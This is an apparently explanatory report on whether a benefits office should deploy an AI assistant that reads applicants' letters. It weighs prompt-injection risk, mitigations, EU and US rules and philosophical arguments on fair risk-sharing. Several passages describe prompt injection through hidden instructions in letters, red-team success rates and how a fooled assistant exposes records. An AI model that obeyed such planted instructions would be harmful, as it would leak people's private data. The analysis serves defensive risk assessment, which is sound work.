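An organisation can also set a limit before it assesses any system. The benefits office might decide never to run a system that it expects to expose more than 50 records a year. With both mitigations, the assistant would pass at 200 attempts but fail if attempts rose a hundredfold. With detection alone, it would fail even at 200. The main advantage of a fixed limit is that an enthusiastic project team would find it hard to negotiate an exception. But the limit ignores benefits, so the office would have to reject an assistant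 that exposed 51 records even if it prevented 5,000 wrongful refusals. It could also accept an assistant that prevented none, as long as exposures stayed within the limit.

The UK Cabinet Office's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* helps government teams set limits in words, using *risk appetite*, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. For each of nine kinds of risk, including security, fairness and legal compliance, an organisation chooses one of five levels, from "averse" to "eager", and its board approves the choice. An organisation that chooses "averse" for security has no tolerance for prompt injection. It could not use any language model that reads letters from strangers, because some risk of prompt injection will remain. A "cautious" organisation accepts limited security risks to support its work, but its board would still have to decide whether "limited" means 4 exposed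 records a year or 400.

Teams that follow the toolkit score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, so a rare catastrophe and an almost certain but trivial harm both score 5. The impact scale also rates any delay of more than 24 hours for people who use a service as catastrophic, so a payment two days late gets the same top score for delay as a wrongful refusal that takes four months to overturn. The scale may suit website outages, but the benefits office would have to write its own.

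The Cabinet Office lists four ways to handle a risk that exceeds the appetite or tolerance: avoid it, limit it, pass some or all of the liability to someone else, or accept it. If the office deploying the system made its vendor pay for leaks, it would protect its own budget, but any leaked addresses would still be exposed.

### Benefit and risk in medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to weigh benefit against risk for decades. The international standard for managing these risks is ISO 14971. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe how the standard and EU law work together. The EU's medical device regulation requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". In practice, a maker has two decisions to make:

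1. It adds safeguards, but may leave out one that would take away more benefit than risk.
2. It judges whether the benefits outweigh all the risk that remains. If they don't, the device stays off the market, even if nobody knows how to make it safer.

ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering the power makes it less dangerous, but below a certain level it no longer works, so the maker doesn't have to lower it that far. At the benefits office, the assistant would be safer if it didn't read handwritten letters, but people who write by hand already wait longest, and they would lose most of the benefit.

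The second decision most distinguishes this approach from asking only whether the office can afford another safeguard. Even if the office had bought every reasonable safeguard, it would still have to decide whether the assistant's benefits justified the remaining risk.

Cost has been a more contentious consideration than usefulness. The 2009 edition of ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, so a maker could consider what a safeguard would cost. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that makers no longer knew when they had reduced risk enough. Some consultants told clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a strict rule leads people to hide the weighing of costs instead of stopping it, and would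 prefer it done openly. In later guidance, ISO recognises that an expensive safeguard can put a useful device out of patients' reach, but warns makers not to use this as a reason to accept unnecessary risk.

The method applies imperfectly to the benefits office. A patient who bears a device's risk usually also benefits from it, but the assistant may expose one person's record while preventing another person from being refused benefits.

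### What "acceptable" means in Article 9

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". For systems like the assistant, the article applies from December 2027.

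The article doesn't define "acceptable" or identify who decides what qualifies. In practice, the provider decides first, so the vendor would have to judge whether the assistant's remaining risk is acceptable before the office saw the assistant.

The history of the text partly explains the disagreement about the word. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required providers to judge the risk "reasonably". They take the meaning of that word from negligence law, where courts in common-law countries consider how likely and severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity.

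The final article contains the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", and it covers only known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. But it leaves out the word "reasonably" before "judged", and also the Parliament's proposal to weigh safeguards against a system's potential benefits. Lawyers on either side can therefore find support in it. The difference matters for the detector, which costs €31,000 a year and prevents harm worth €14,400:

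| Reading of Article 9 | Must the assistant include the detector? |
|---|---|
| Reduce risk as far as technically feasible, whatever it costs | Yes, because developers know how to build one |
| Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Yes, unless it costs more than €43,200 |
| Compare cost and benefit in the ordinary way | No |

Teichmann supports the second reading. Gasiola and colleagues also see a balancing exercise in the Act, but a broader one that includes the system's purpose. They point out that the Act bans AI that infers emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, so the legislators must have considered purpose. They also think severity comes first, and that no purpose can justify a system that violates the core of a fundamental right. Prainsack and Forgó, in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, criticise the Act for considering risks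 but not benefits, which they say could hinder new technology and still fail to protect the public.

Both views of benefits have some merit. Benefits clearly influenced which uses the legislators banned. But Article 9 itself gives providers no instruction to weigh them, and a vendor that relied on its assistant's usefulness to excuse a risk could not be sure the law allowed it. The vendor would have to include the permission limit under all three readings in the table, because the limit is a design measure that is technically feasible and costs little.

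In *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the Act, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC chose not to specify an acceptable level of risk. The draft instead requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, also titled *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date, about eight months before the rules apply to systems like the office's. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) borrows a definition of acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and calls setting such thresholds an open problem. A software vendor isn't in a good position to find out what society accepts, which is why Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected people to have a say.

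Vendors left to choose the method may choose the one that suits them, which Gasiola and colleagues call *risk hacking*. Estimating probabilities only from observed events gives a probability of zero to any harm that hasn't happened yet, so a vendor that never tested for prompt injection could report no successful attacks and call the risk nil. Article 9 makes this harder, because providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. They must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional according to CEN-CENELEC's draft, and a vendor would struggle to argue that a hidden instruction in a letter was unforeseeable.

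### When nobody knows how many attacks will come

Every rule so far requires an estimate of the harm, and the office's estimate depends on its least reliable figure, the 200 attempts a year. The next table shows what would happen if attempts rose a hundredfold. The break-even is how many times as bad as a wrongful refusal each exposure would have to be for the harm from exposures to equal the benefit of preventing 400 wrongful refusals.

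| Mitigations | Records exposed, 200 attempts | Break-even | Records exposed, 20,000 attempts | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 100 | 400 | 1 |
| Permission limit alone | 40 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Detection alone | 2,000 | 0.2 | 200,000 | 0.002 |

With both mitigations, the rise lowers the break-even from 100 to 1. Most people would agree that an ordinary leak is less than 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing a family, but they would disagree about whether it is as bad. The case for the assistant would therefore go from strong to doubtful, even though the assistant had not changed. With detection alone, the case is weak even before any rise, because 2,000 leaks cancel the gain if each is only a fifth as bad as a refusal.

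The benefit is uncertain too. If the pilot of 39,000 applications finds exactly the difference the office expects, the plausible range still runs from about 120 to 680 refusals prevented a year. On the other side, attackers who bring methods that already worked elsewhere might succeed half the time, which would mean 100 exposures from 200 attempts. With both mitigations in place, the break-even then varies like this:

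| Refusals prevented | 4 records exposed | 100 records exposed | 400 records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 680 | 170 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

A risk owner who sees only the 100 in the middle row would misjudge how safe the decision is, because the highest figure in the table is more than 500 times the lowest.

More testing would do little to narrow this range. After the red team's result, the plausible success rate is about 1% to 3.5%, or 2 to 7 exposed records at 200 attempts. Another month of red teaming might narrow that to 3 to 5 records, but it wouldn't help the office predict whether there will be 200 attempts or 20,000.

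Gasiola and colleagues describe a choice between the upper end of such a range, which errs towards caution, and the lower end, which avoids unnecessary restrictions. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. The office should also decide which end to use before seeing the figures, or the project team will find reasons to prefer the lower one.

A more cautious method is to choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose an exposure is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. At 200 attempts, using the assistant with both mitigations does as much good as preventing 392 wrongful refusals a year. At 20,000 attempts, it does as much harm as adding 400. Keeping present practice has a better worst case, with no gain or loss, so the office would reject the assistant. If the office instead weighted each outcome by its probability, it would approve the assistant as long as it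 put the chance of the hundredfold rise below about 49%.

An office that followed the worst-case method consistently would never deploy anything that attackers could reach, because someone can always imagine a worse case, such as a thousandfold rise. It would also be counting the worst case for the assistant but not for present practice, which might be a recession that doubles the number of applications and leads tired caseworkers to refuse thousands of families by mistake.

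Limiting the worst case is more useful. The permission limit does this by restricting each attempt to one record. The office could reduce the worst case further by letting the assistant process only applications from people whose identity staff have already checked, so that a thief would need a new stolen identity for every few tries. Hiding addresses makes the worst exposures much less harmful, although it doesn't reduce the number of exposures.

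These measures help even if the office is wrong about how many attackers will come, so it should pay for them first when money is short. It still needs the detector, because the permission limit alone would allow 4,000 exposures at 20,000 attempts.

### Whether AI agents suit work like this

Some security officials think organisations should keep AI agents away from such work for now. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). This advice leaves the office to decide how much risk it can tolerate. It may go ahead if it could accept 400 exposed records in a bad year, but it should keep language models away from addresses if even one leaked address would be intolerable.

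The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including eliminating low-value processes. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

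The benefits assistant doesn't fit that advice. It reads people's financial papers and looks up records, and the office rated its inherent risk as high. The office might reply that the risk is low once the mitigations are in place. The advice may allow this, because the agencies don't say whether "low-risk" means before or after mitigation. They also recommend controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval and credentials issued only when needed, which agents doing only low-risk work would seldom need. But benefits records remain sensitive whatever the mitigations. If the office goes ahead, it will be going against the advice of six national agencies, and it should say so and give its reasons.

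Developers take a different view in practice and release agents they know attackers can sometimes fool. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 even though, in its own stronger test, an automated attacker still succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with extra safeguards on. Developers justify such releases by pointing to what agents can do for people and to layers of defence. For example, the safeguards on Anthropic's browser agent held one set of attacks to a 0.5% success rate. Supporters can also argue that people are allowed to read email even though they sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

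These are reasonable arguments, but a developer can't complete them for a deployer. Suppose attacks on the benefits assistant succeeded 0.5% of the time. With 200 attempts a year, the office should expect one success, exposing 500 records without the permission limit or one record with it. With 20,000 attempts a year, it should expect 100 successes, exposing 50,000 records without the limit or 100 with it. The developer knows the success rate, at least for its own tests, but only the office can find out what data each successful attack would expose.

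Both sides also have incentives that favour their conclusions, and neither has to weigh 400 wrongful refusals against 4 exposed records. Developers earn money when organisations adopt agents. Security agencies have to deal with breaches but get no credit when a family receives its benefits on time.

The agencies seem right about the assistant as the vendor ships it, with access to every record the office holds. Even at the low attack estimate, it would expose 20,000 records a year. The version with both mitigations is a closer call. If the pilot confirms the benefit and the office hides addresses from the assistant, a blanket ban on sensitive work looks too strict. But the agencies' preference for low-risk tasks suggests another option, which the office should assess before it decides. An assistant that only checked for missing pages might prevent 100 wrongful refusals a year (another invented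 figure) without looking up any records. The other 300 refusals that the full assistant would prevent would then have to outweigh its 4 exposures. The break-even would fall from 100 to 75 at 200 attempts, and to 0.75 if attempts rose a hundredfold.

### The cost of not deploying

If the office's estimate is right, the assistant could prevent 400 wrongful refusals a year, so each month without it leads to about 33. Some of the families refused will fall behind on the rent. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the AI systems with the most to offer society may also carry the highest risks, because both the benefits and the risks come from using them for important decisions. A rule that made such systems too expensive or too slow to introduce would also harm the people they could have helped.

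The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian officers to consider the expected benefits before they decide whether to proceed with a use whose risks are significant but can be mitigated. That is sensible, and the office can weigh the benefits lost by delaying the system as well as by rejecting it. Suppose the vendor needs six months to build the permission limit. Launching immediately with detection alone would prevent about 200 wrongful refusals in that time but expose about 1,000 records. The office should launch immediately only if it thinks an exposure is, on average, less than a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal.

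The same calculation can also support deployment. If both mitigations were already working and the vendor wanted another six months to halve the attacks' remaining success rate, the delay would prevent about two exposures at the current rate of attack but result in 200 wrongful refusals. An office that kept postponing the launch for improvements of that size would harm people in order to look careful.

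The harm from not deploying the assistant depends on what the office would do instead. If a shorter form would prevent 300 of the 400 wrongful refusals, not deploying the assistant would leave only the other 100, and the break-even at 4 exposures would fall from 100 to 25. Vendors who estimate the harm from delay will usually assume that the office would otherwise do nothing.

Officials may find wrongful refusals easier to ignore than leaks. If the assistant exposes a woman's address, she may find out why, and so may a newspaper. A family that a tired caseworker wrongly refuses will never learn that the assistant would have caught the mistake if it had been deployed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be tempted to reject the assistant, while a project team that has worked on it for a year will be tempted to approve it. The risk owner should see estimates of the harm expected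 from approving the assistant and from rejecting it side by side, prepared with equal care.

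## When benefits to some people do not justify risks to others

If the office's estimates are right, the assistant will prevent 400 wrongful refusals a year and expose 4 records. The 4 people whose records are exposed may not be among those it helps. For example, the office still keeps files on people who claimed years ago and will never apply again. A thief can apply in one of their names, and the permission limit will then let the assistant open that person's record.

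Suppose, with an invented figure, that the office holds a million records and that most thieves pick names at random. Over a year, three people's prospects might look like this:

| Person | Fall in the chance of a wrongful refusal | Chance that an attacker gets their record |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Former claimant who won't apply again | None | 1 in 250,000 |
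| Applicant in hiding from a violent ex-partner | 1 in 500 | 1 in 17 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that the ex-partner applies in her name three times, with a 2% chance of success each time. The typical applicant's expected benefit is much larger than their risk. But the former claimant faces a tiny risk with no benefit, and the woman in hiding faces a large risk for a small benefit.

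The total can also fall while some applicants become worse off. Suppose wrongful refusals doubled from 60 to 120 a year for the 5% of applicants with second-language papers, and fell from 1,140 to 680 for everyone else. The total would still fall from 1,200 to 800.

### What adding up leaves out

Ordinary risk-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) objects to this with the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The factory may do the country more good than harm, but its neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the money.

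The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two options. One gives a single person a 90% chance of being killed, and the other gives each of 100 people a 1% chance. The first has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must choose the first. Many people would think it unfair to put so much risk on one person for so small a reduction in expected deaths.

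Adding up benefits and risks across people is easier to defend when the same kind of decision comes up many times. Hansson grants that if compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. The same reasoning supports deploying the assistant. The 400 families it would help have as good a claim to the office's concern as the former claimant, and a rule that ignored the total would be hard to justify to them. But the office also owes the former claimant a reason for putting her at risk, and it isn't obvious that she should accept "other people gained" as that reason.

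### A fair scheme of risks

Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by other people, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Hansson then tries out five rules for when something does. Each makes a risk acceptable only on a certain condition:

| Condition | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|
| A greater benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | It passes on the total |
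| A greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs it | It fails because of the former claimant |
| As above, or several people share the same risk and the exposed person gains from the arrangement | It still fails because of her |
| The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage | It may pass, because the benefits system once supported her |
| That system is also equitable | It depends on whether she gets a fair share |

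Hansson rejects the second rule because it would let people stop strangers from driving. The third lets drivers put one another at risk, but it doesn't allow people to exchange different kinds of risk, such as when each of two factories pollutes the homes of the other's customers. The fourth would allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson instead offers the fifth as a preliminary proposal.

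Under the fifth rule, the office could tell the former claimant that she drew benefits when she needed them, from a system that put other people's records at risk, and that she may need it again. This answer is reasonable but not sufficient. Nearly everyone gains from having a benefits system, so the office could use the same argument to excuse the assistant as the vendor ships it, with 20,000 exposed records a year. The office should therefore also compare the benefits system with and without the assistant, and check whether anyone's risk grows without a fair return. The second-language applicants would have a strong complaint, because their wrongful refusals would double while everyone else's fell, and the office could prevent this by sending their papers to a caseworker without a proposal.

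*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) quotes a fuller version of the rule, which Hansson published in 2013. This version also requires that exposed people accept the practice by using its advantages, and that they have as much influence over their own exposure as possible without destroying the benefits that justify it. Morgan-Knapp objects that Hansson requires the practice to be "justice-seeking" without explaining how much concern for justice is enough. That requirement therefore gives little help to an official deciding whether a risk is unjust. The requirement that people have influence over their exposure is more concrete. For instance, the office could let a person in hiding mark her record so that the assistant cannot open it.

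### Giving each person a reason

Under *contractualism*, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so small losses to many people can't add up to outweigh a great loss to one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. However many people would be spared, none of them has a complaint as strong as Ann's.

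Contractualists disagree about risk because a person's complaint can be weak before the harm and very strong after it. Johann Frick argued in 2015 for the *ex ante* view, which considers each person's prospects beforehand. In Frick's example, as Rüger sets it out, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. A doctor who cared only about one of the children would choose the second vaccine, and could give every child that reason, although about 1,000 of them will die.

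The *ex post* view considers the harm that people can be expected to end up with. If the doctor chooses the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die because it fails, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On this view, the doctor must therefore choose the first vaccine. Scanlon originally held this view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

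On the ex ante view, the office can easily justify the assistant to a typical applicant, because it lowers her chance of a wrongful refusal by 500 times as much as it raises her chance of exposure. The former claimant is more like Jeb, an Amish farmer whom several of these philosophers discuss. Jeb never flies, but he lives under a flight path and may be hit by falling debris. Morgan-Knapp first concludes that governments should allow risky activities only in ways that leave nobody worse off in expectation, then worries that this would rule out nearly all industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism suggests a broader justification, that Jeb gains from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own goals. Like Hansson's exchange of risks, this justification is weak because a broad enough principle could excuse almost any risk to Jeb.

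The ex post view gives a different result. With 4 exposures expected a year, there is a 98% chance of at least one, so somebody will almost certainly have a complaint. But if the office rejects the assistant, 400 more families will have one. If a wrongful refusal is worse than an ordinary leak, the families have the stronger complaint and the office may go ahead. But if one exposure in ten revealed the address of someone like the woman in hiding, the office should expect about four such exposures in ten years. A woman whose ex-partner then found and attacked her would have a stronger complaint than any refused family, however many families there were, so the office would have to hide the addresses before using the assistant.

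Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view is that it makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of strong glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let the villain shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring their occupants and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favours killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make a moral difference.

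An office that never checked its results for second-language papers would be in the position of someone choosing between opaque boxes. It would see the average chance of a wrongful refusal fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, and could tell every applicant that the assistant was in their interest. But Frick defends acting without full information when the test would be very expensive, and the office could check for this problem cheaply. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for ignorance about who will suffer. On that view, the office could not discount an applicant's complaint because it had failed to check.

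### A right not to be put at risk

Other philosophers try to protect people like the former claimant with a right against risk. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If any chance counts as a violation, people violate their neighbours' rights by driving to work, and the office violates its clients' rights by keeping paper files that a burglar could steal. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two replies and finds serious practical problems with both. Defenders of the right can set a threshold below which a risk does not violate it, or they can permit some infringements and require compensation for all of them.

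A threshold would at least single out the person who most needs protection. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for risks of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The former claimant's risk of 1 in 250,000 lies between them, and is mostly a risk of something much milder than death. The woman in hiding faces a risk of 1 in 17, which is far too high to ignore. But it is hard to derive any particular number from the idea of a right. Nozick pointed out that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights doesn't ignore small harms, so it has no obvious basis for ignoring small probabilities. An office could also get under a threshold by splitting one risky system into ten. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* describes earlier attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights as no more than philosophical sketches.

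The idea of a right does explain why the office owes people a justification even if no attack succeeds. The law review site Jotwell discusses John Oberdiek's argument that imposing a risk is *prima facie* wrong, apart from any injury or distress it causes. If the ex-partner tries three times and fails, the woman in hiding may never know, but she would still have good reason to ask why the office gave him a 1 in 17 chance.

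### Consent, compensation and appeal

Consent would resolve many of these complaints, but applicants can seldom give it freely. An applicant who needs the money for rent can't easily refuse a condition of applying. Hansson adds that if every risk required everyone's actual consent, each person could veto a neighbour's car or coal fire. Asking what people *would* agree to doesn't solve the problem, because reasonable people follow different rules about risk.

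Giving applicants a real alternative matters more than getting their signatures. If they can choose a caseworker who doesn't use the assistant, and their applications take no longer, they have a chance to avoid some of the risk. Scanlon gives weight to such chances even if people don't take them. In one of his examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. Someone who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity can't hold the city responsible for the damage to her lungs.

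In a variant of this example, the city could remove the waste secretly, and fewer people would be hurt because nobody would come to look. Contractualists still favour the warning, since people have reason to object to officials who hide risks because they don't trust the public to respond sensibly. The benefits office has a similar choice, because a notice about the assistant may put some people off applying. It should publish the notice anyway and help those people apply.

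If a woman's ex-partner applies in her name, choosing a caseworker instead of the assistant for her own application doesn't protect her. The office has to attach her refusal of the assistant to her record, so that it covers every application made in her name. The former claimant can't refuse unless the office tells her about the assistant, and the office may not think to tell someone who isn't applying.

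Compensation for a risk can be paid to everyone exposed to it beforehand, or only to those harmed afterwards. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, supposes that Jeb has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm to falling debris, and that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. Before any accident, giving 50 cents to everyone under the flight path has the same expected value for each person as promising $500,000 to whoever is hit. The ex ante view therefore gives no reason to prefer paying those who are hit, but it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents.

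The office could make the same mistake. At €400 per exposure, it could pay €400 to each of the 4 people whose records leak, or €0.0016 in advance to each of the million people at risk. Both schemes cost €1,600, but only the first meaningfully compensates the victims. Endörfer considers the reply that people would insist on the first scheme because they fear or dislike risk, and answers that a somewhat larger advance payment could offset that too. Endörfer prefers the ex post view, which supports paying the people actually harmed and permits many risky activities if those people are paid enough.

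Some harms cannot be compensated. Endörfer gives death as an example, and adds that nobody may fire a gun at strangers' legs even if they pay for the injuries. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. The office could help 4 people a year, and perhaps 40, to change their bank details and deal with any fraud, but it could hardly help 20,000. Even for one woman in hiding, it might be able to pay for a move but could not make her old address safe again.

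If the office wrongly refuses a family, the family needs a way to contest the decision before anyone discusses compensation. An appeal can recover the money and force the office to explain the refusal, but only if the family realises that something is wrong. The refusal letter should therefore state the income the assistant read, so the family can see that it read 1,900 as 2,900. Someone whose record leaks has no decision to appeal, so she depends on the office to notice the leak and tell her.

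### When an attacker does the harm

The office may feel that a leak is the thief's fault. Philosophers offer less help with questions of responsibility than with risk in general. In *Risk and Responsibility*, Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist note that little has been written on exactly how risk and responsibility are related.

The best argument for the office is that the thief acted freely. Lawyers call such an act a *new intervening act* when it breaks the causal link between someone's earlier conduct and the harm. A postal service isn't to blame for the blackmail letters it unknowingly delivers. If it were, criminals could make the staff of any public service guilty by misusing the service, and could close it by threatening to misuse it. Intentions also matter. According to the encyclopedia entry on risk, throwing a brick at someone from a tall building is morally different from throwing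 one down without checking whether anyone is below. The office was at worst careless, like the person who didn't check, whereas the thief intended harm.

The second person also does something wrong, but the office knows more about the danger. It expected 4 leaks a year, and it created the opening for them by connecting the assistant to its records. A decorator who leaves a client's front door open, on a street where burglaries are common, can't answer the client's complaint by blaming the burglar. Unlike the client, who chose the decorator, people who need benefits have no other office to trust with their files.

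The case against the office seems stronger here. The thief can be fully to blame for stealing the record while the office is also to blame for failing to protect it, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount they have to divide. The office's blame depends on how foreseeable the attack was and how easily the office could have prevented the harm. It would deserve a great deal of blame if it knowingly launched the system with detection but no permission limit. If it had both mitigations and lost a record to a method that no tester could reasonably have anticipated, it might deserve none. It would still have to tell the victim and repair what it could, because it chose to expose her to a risk she hadn't agreed to.

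The threat of attack is an even weaker excuse for harm caused by the office's own defences. The office bought its classifier because of fraudsters and thieves, but it sets the threshold and decides how many staff will clear the queue. It therefore has to justify delaying the 2,000 or so honest applicants whom the classifier wrongly flags each year.

### What testing can contribute

The claim that using the assistant wrongs nobody depends partly on facts that the office can check. It can measure whether second-language applicants do worse, whether the route without the assistant is as fast as promised, and how long a successful appeal takes. Its testers can apply as an invented woman in hiding and see whether the mark on her record works. If the assistant doubled wrongful refusals for second-language applicants and the office could easily have avoided this, the office would have wronged them,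 whatever happened to the total.

A good result is weaker evidence, because a test can miss a harm that matters. Hansson describes an "ethical gap" between the risks that studies can detect and those that people find acceptable. Even a sensitive study may miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100 of dying from a common disease, although most people would consider a risk of 1 in 1,000 serious. The office's pilot of 39,000 applications has the same problem. Each arm would include about 975 second-language applications. If their rate of wrongful refusals doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, the office should expect about 12 wrongful refusals instead of 6, and it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference.

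Other parts of the claim need an argument, because no pilot can measure whether past benefits are a fair return for the former claimant's present risk, or whether someone who can't pay the rent has really consented. Hansson's approach at least makes clear that the office needs reasons for exposing a particular person to the risk, not just reasons for accepting the risk in general.

One way to apply this is to draft a letter to each kind of person at risk. The office could honestly tell the former claimant that her risk is about 1 in 250,000 a year, that the system which once supported her relies on people sharing such risks, and that the office will inform and compensate her if her record leaks. If the assistant could still see addresses, the office would have to tell the woman in hiding that her ex-partner has a 1 in 17 chance of finding her, and that it accepts this risk because the assistant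 prevents other people from being wrongly refused. She could reasonably reject that explanation, so the office would have to hide her address before using the assistant.

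## Approving, limiting and withdrawing a deployment

The risk owner signs the office's letters to the former claimant and the woman in hiding, and so accepts a risk that mostly falls on other people. A risk owner needs the authority to refuse the launch, the money to order another safeguard, and a post in which they will have to answer for the results.

The head of the project team shouldn't decide whether to approve the deployment. Refusing would mean telling colleagues that they had wasted a year, and people who build a system tend to look for the failures they have already fixed. The vendor has an even stronger reason to say yes, because it gets paid. The head of security is likely to be too cautious, because they would take the blame for a leak but not for a wrongful refusal. The director of benefit decisions answers for both, so is probably the best choice. But the director may also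 have ordered the assistant and promised a shorter queue, so somebody with no stake in the launch should review the assessment first.

### What US agencies must do before they approve

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) divides the work in much this way in M-25-21, its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. OMB wants trained officials to accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. For high-impact AI, the independent reviewer's comments must reach the person accepting the risk, so that person can't later claim not to have known about a problem the reviewer raised. The reviewer has no veto, so an official can accept the risk even after reading that nobody tested handwritten letters.

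The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and cover the effects of both using and not using AI. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model must still test it, either by querying it or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Querying is safer because the agency doesn't have to hand over its test data. After launch, the agency must monitor the AI, train the people who operate it and offer those affected a timely human review. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

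OMB allows exceptions:

- **Reclassification.** An official can state in writing that a use on OMB's presumed high-impact list isn't high-impact, because the AI's output isn't a principal basis for a decision.
- **Pilots.** A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

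### How agencies have complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. Agencies posted many of these inventories before the deadline, when missing information was a warning sign but did not yet violate the requirement.

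FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that by the deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Even a department with many risky uses could therefore comply. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

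Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded an identity tool without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had listed. The department's immigration agency moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. FedScoop had reported in January that the same agency had been using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, before completing an impact assessment. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department still fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

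Other agencies had gaps too. The IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses, according to a report described in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to the congressional watchdog GAO (2026).

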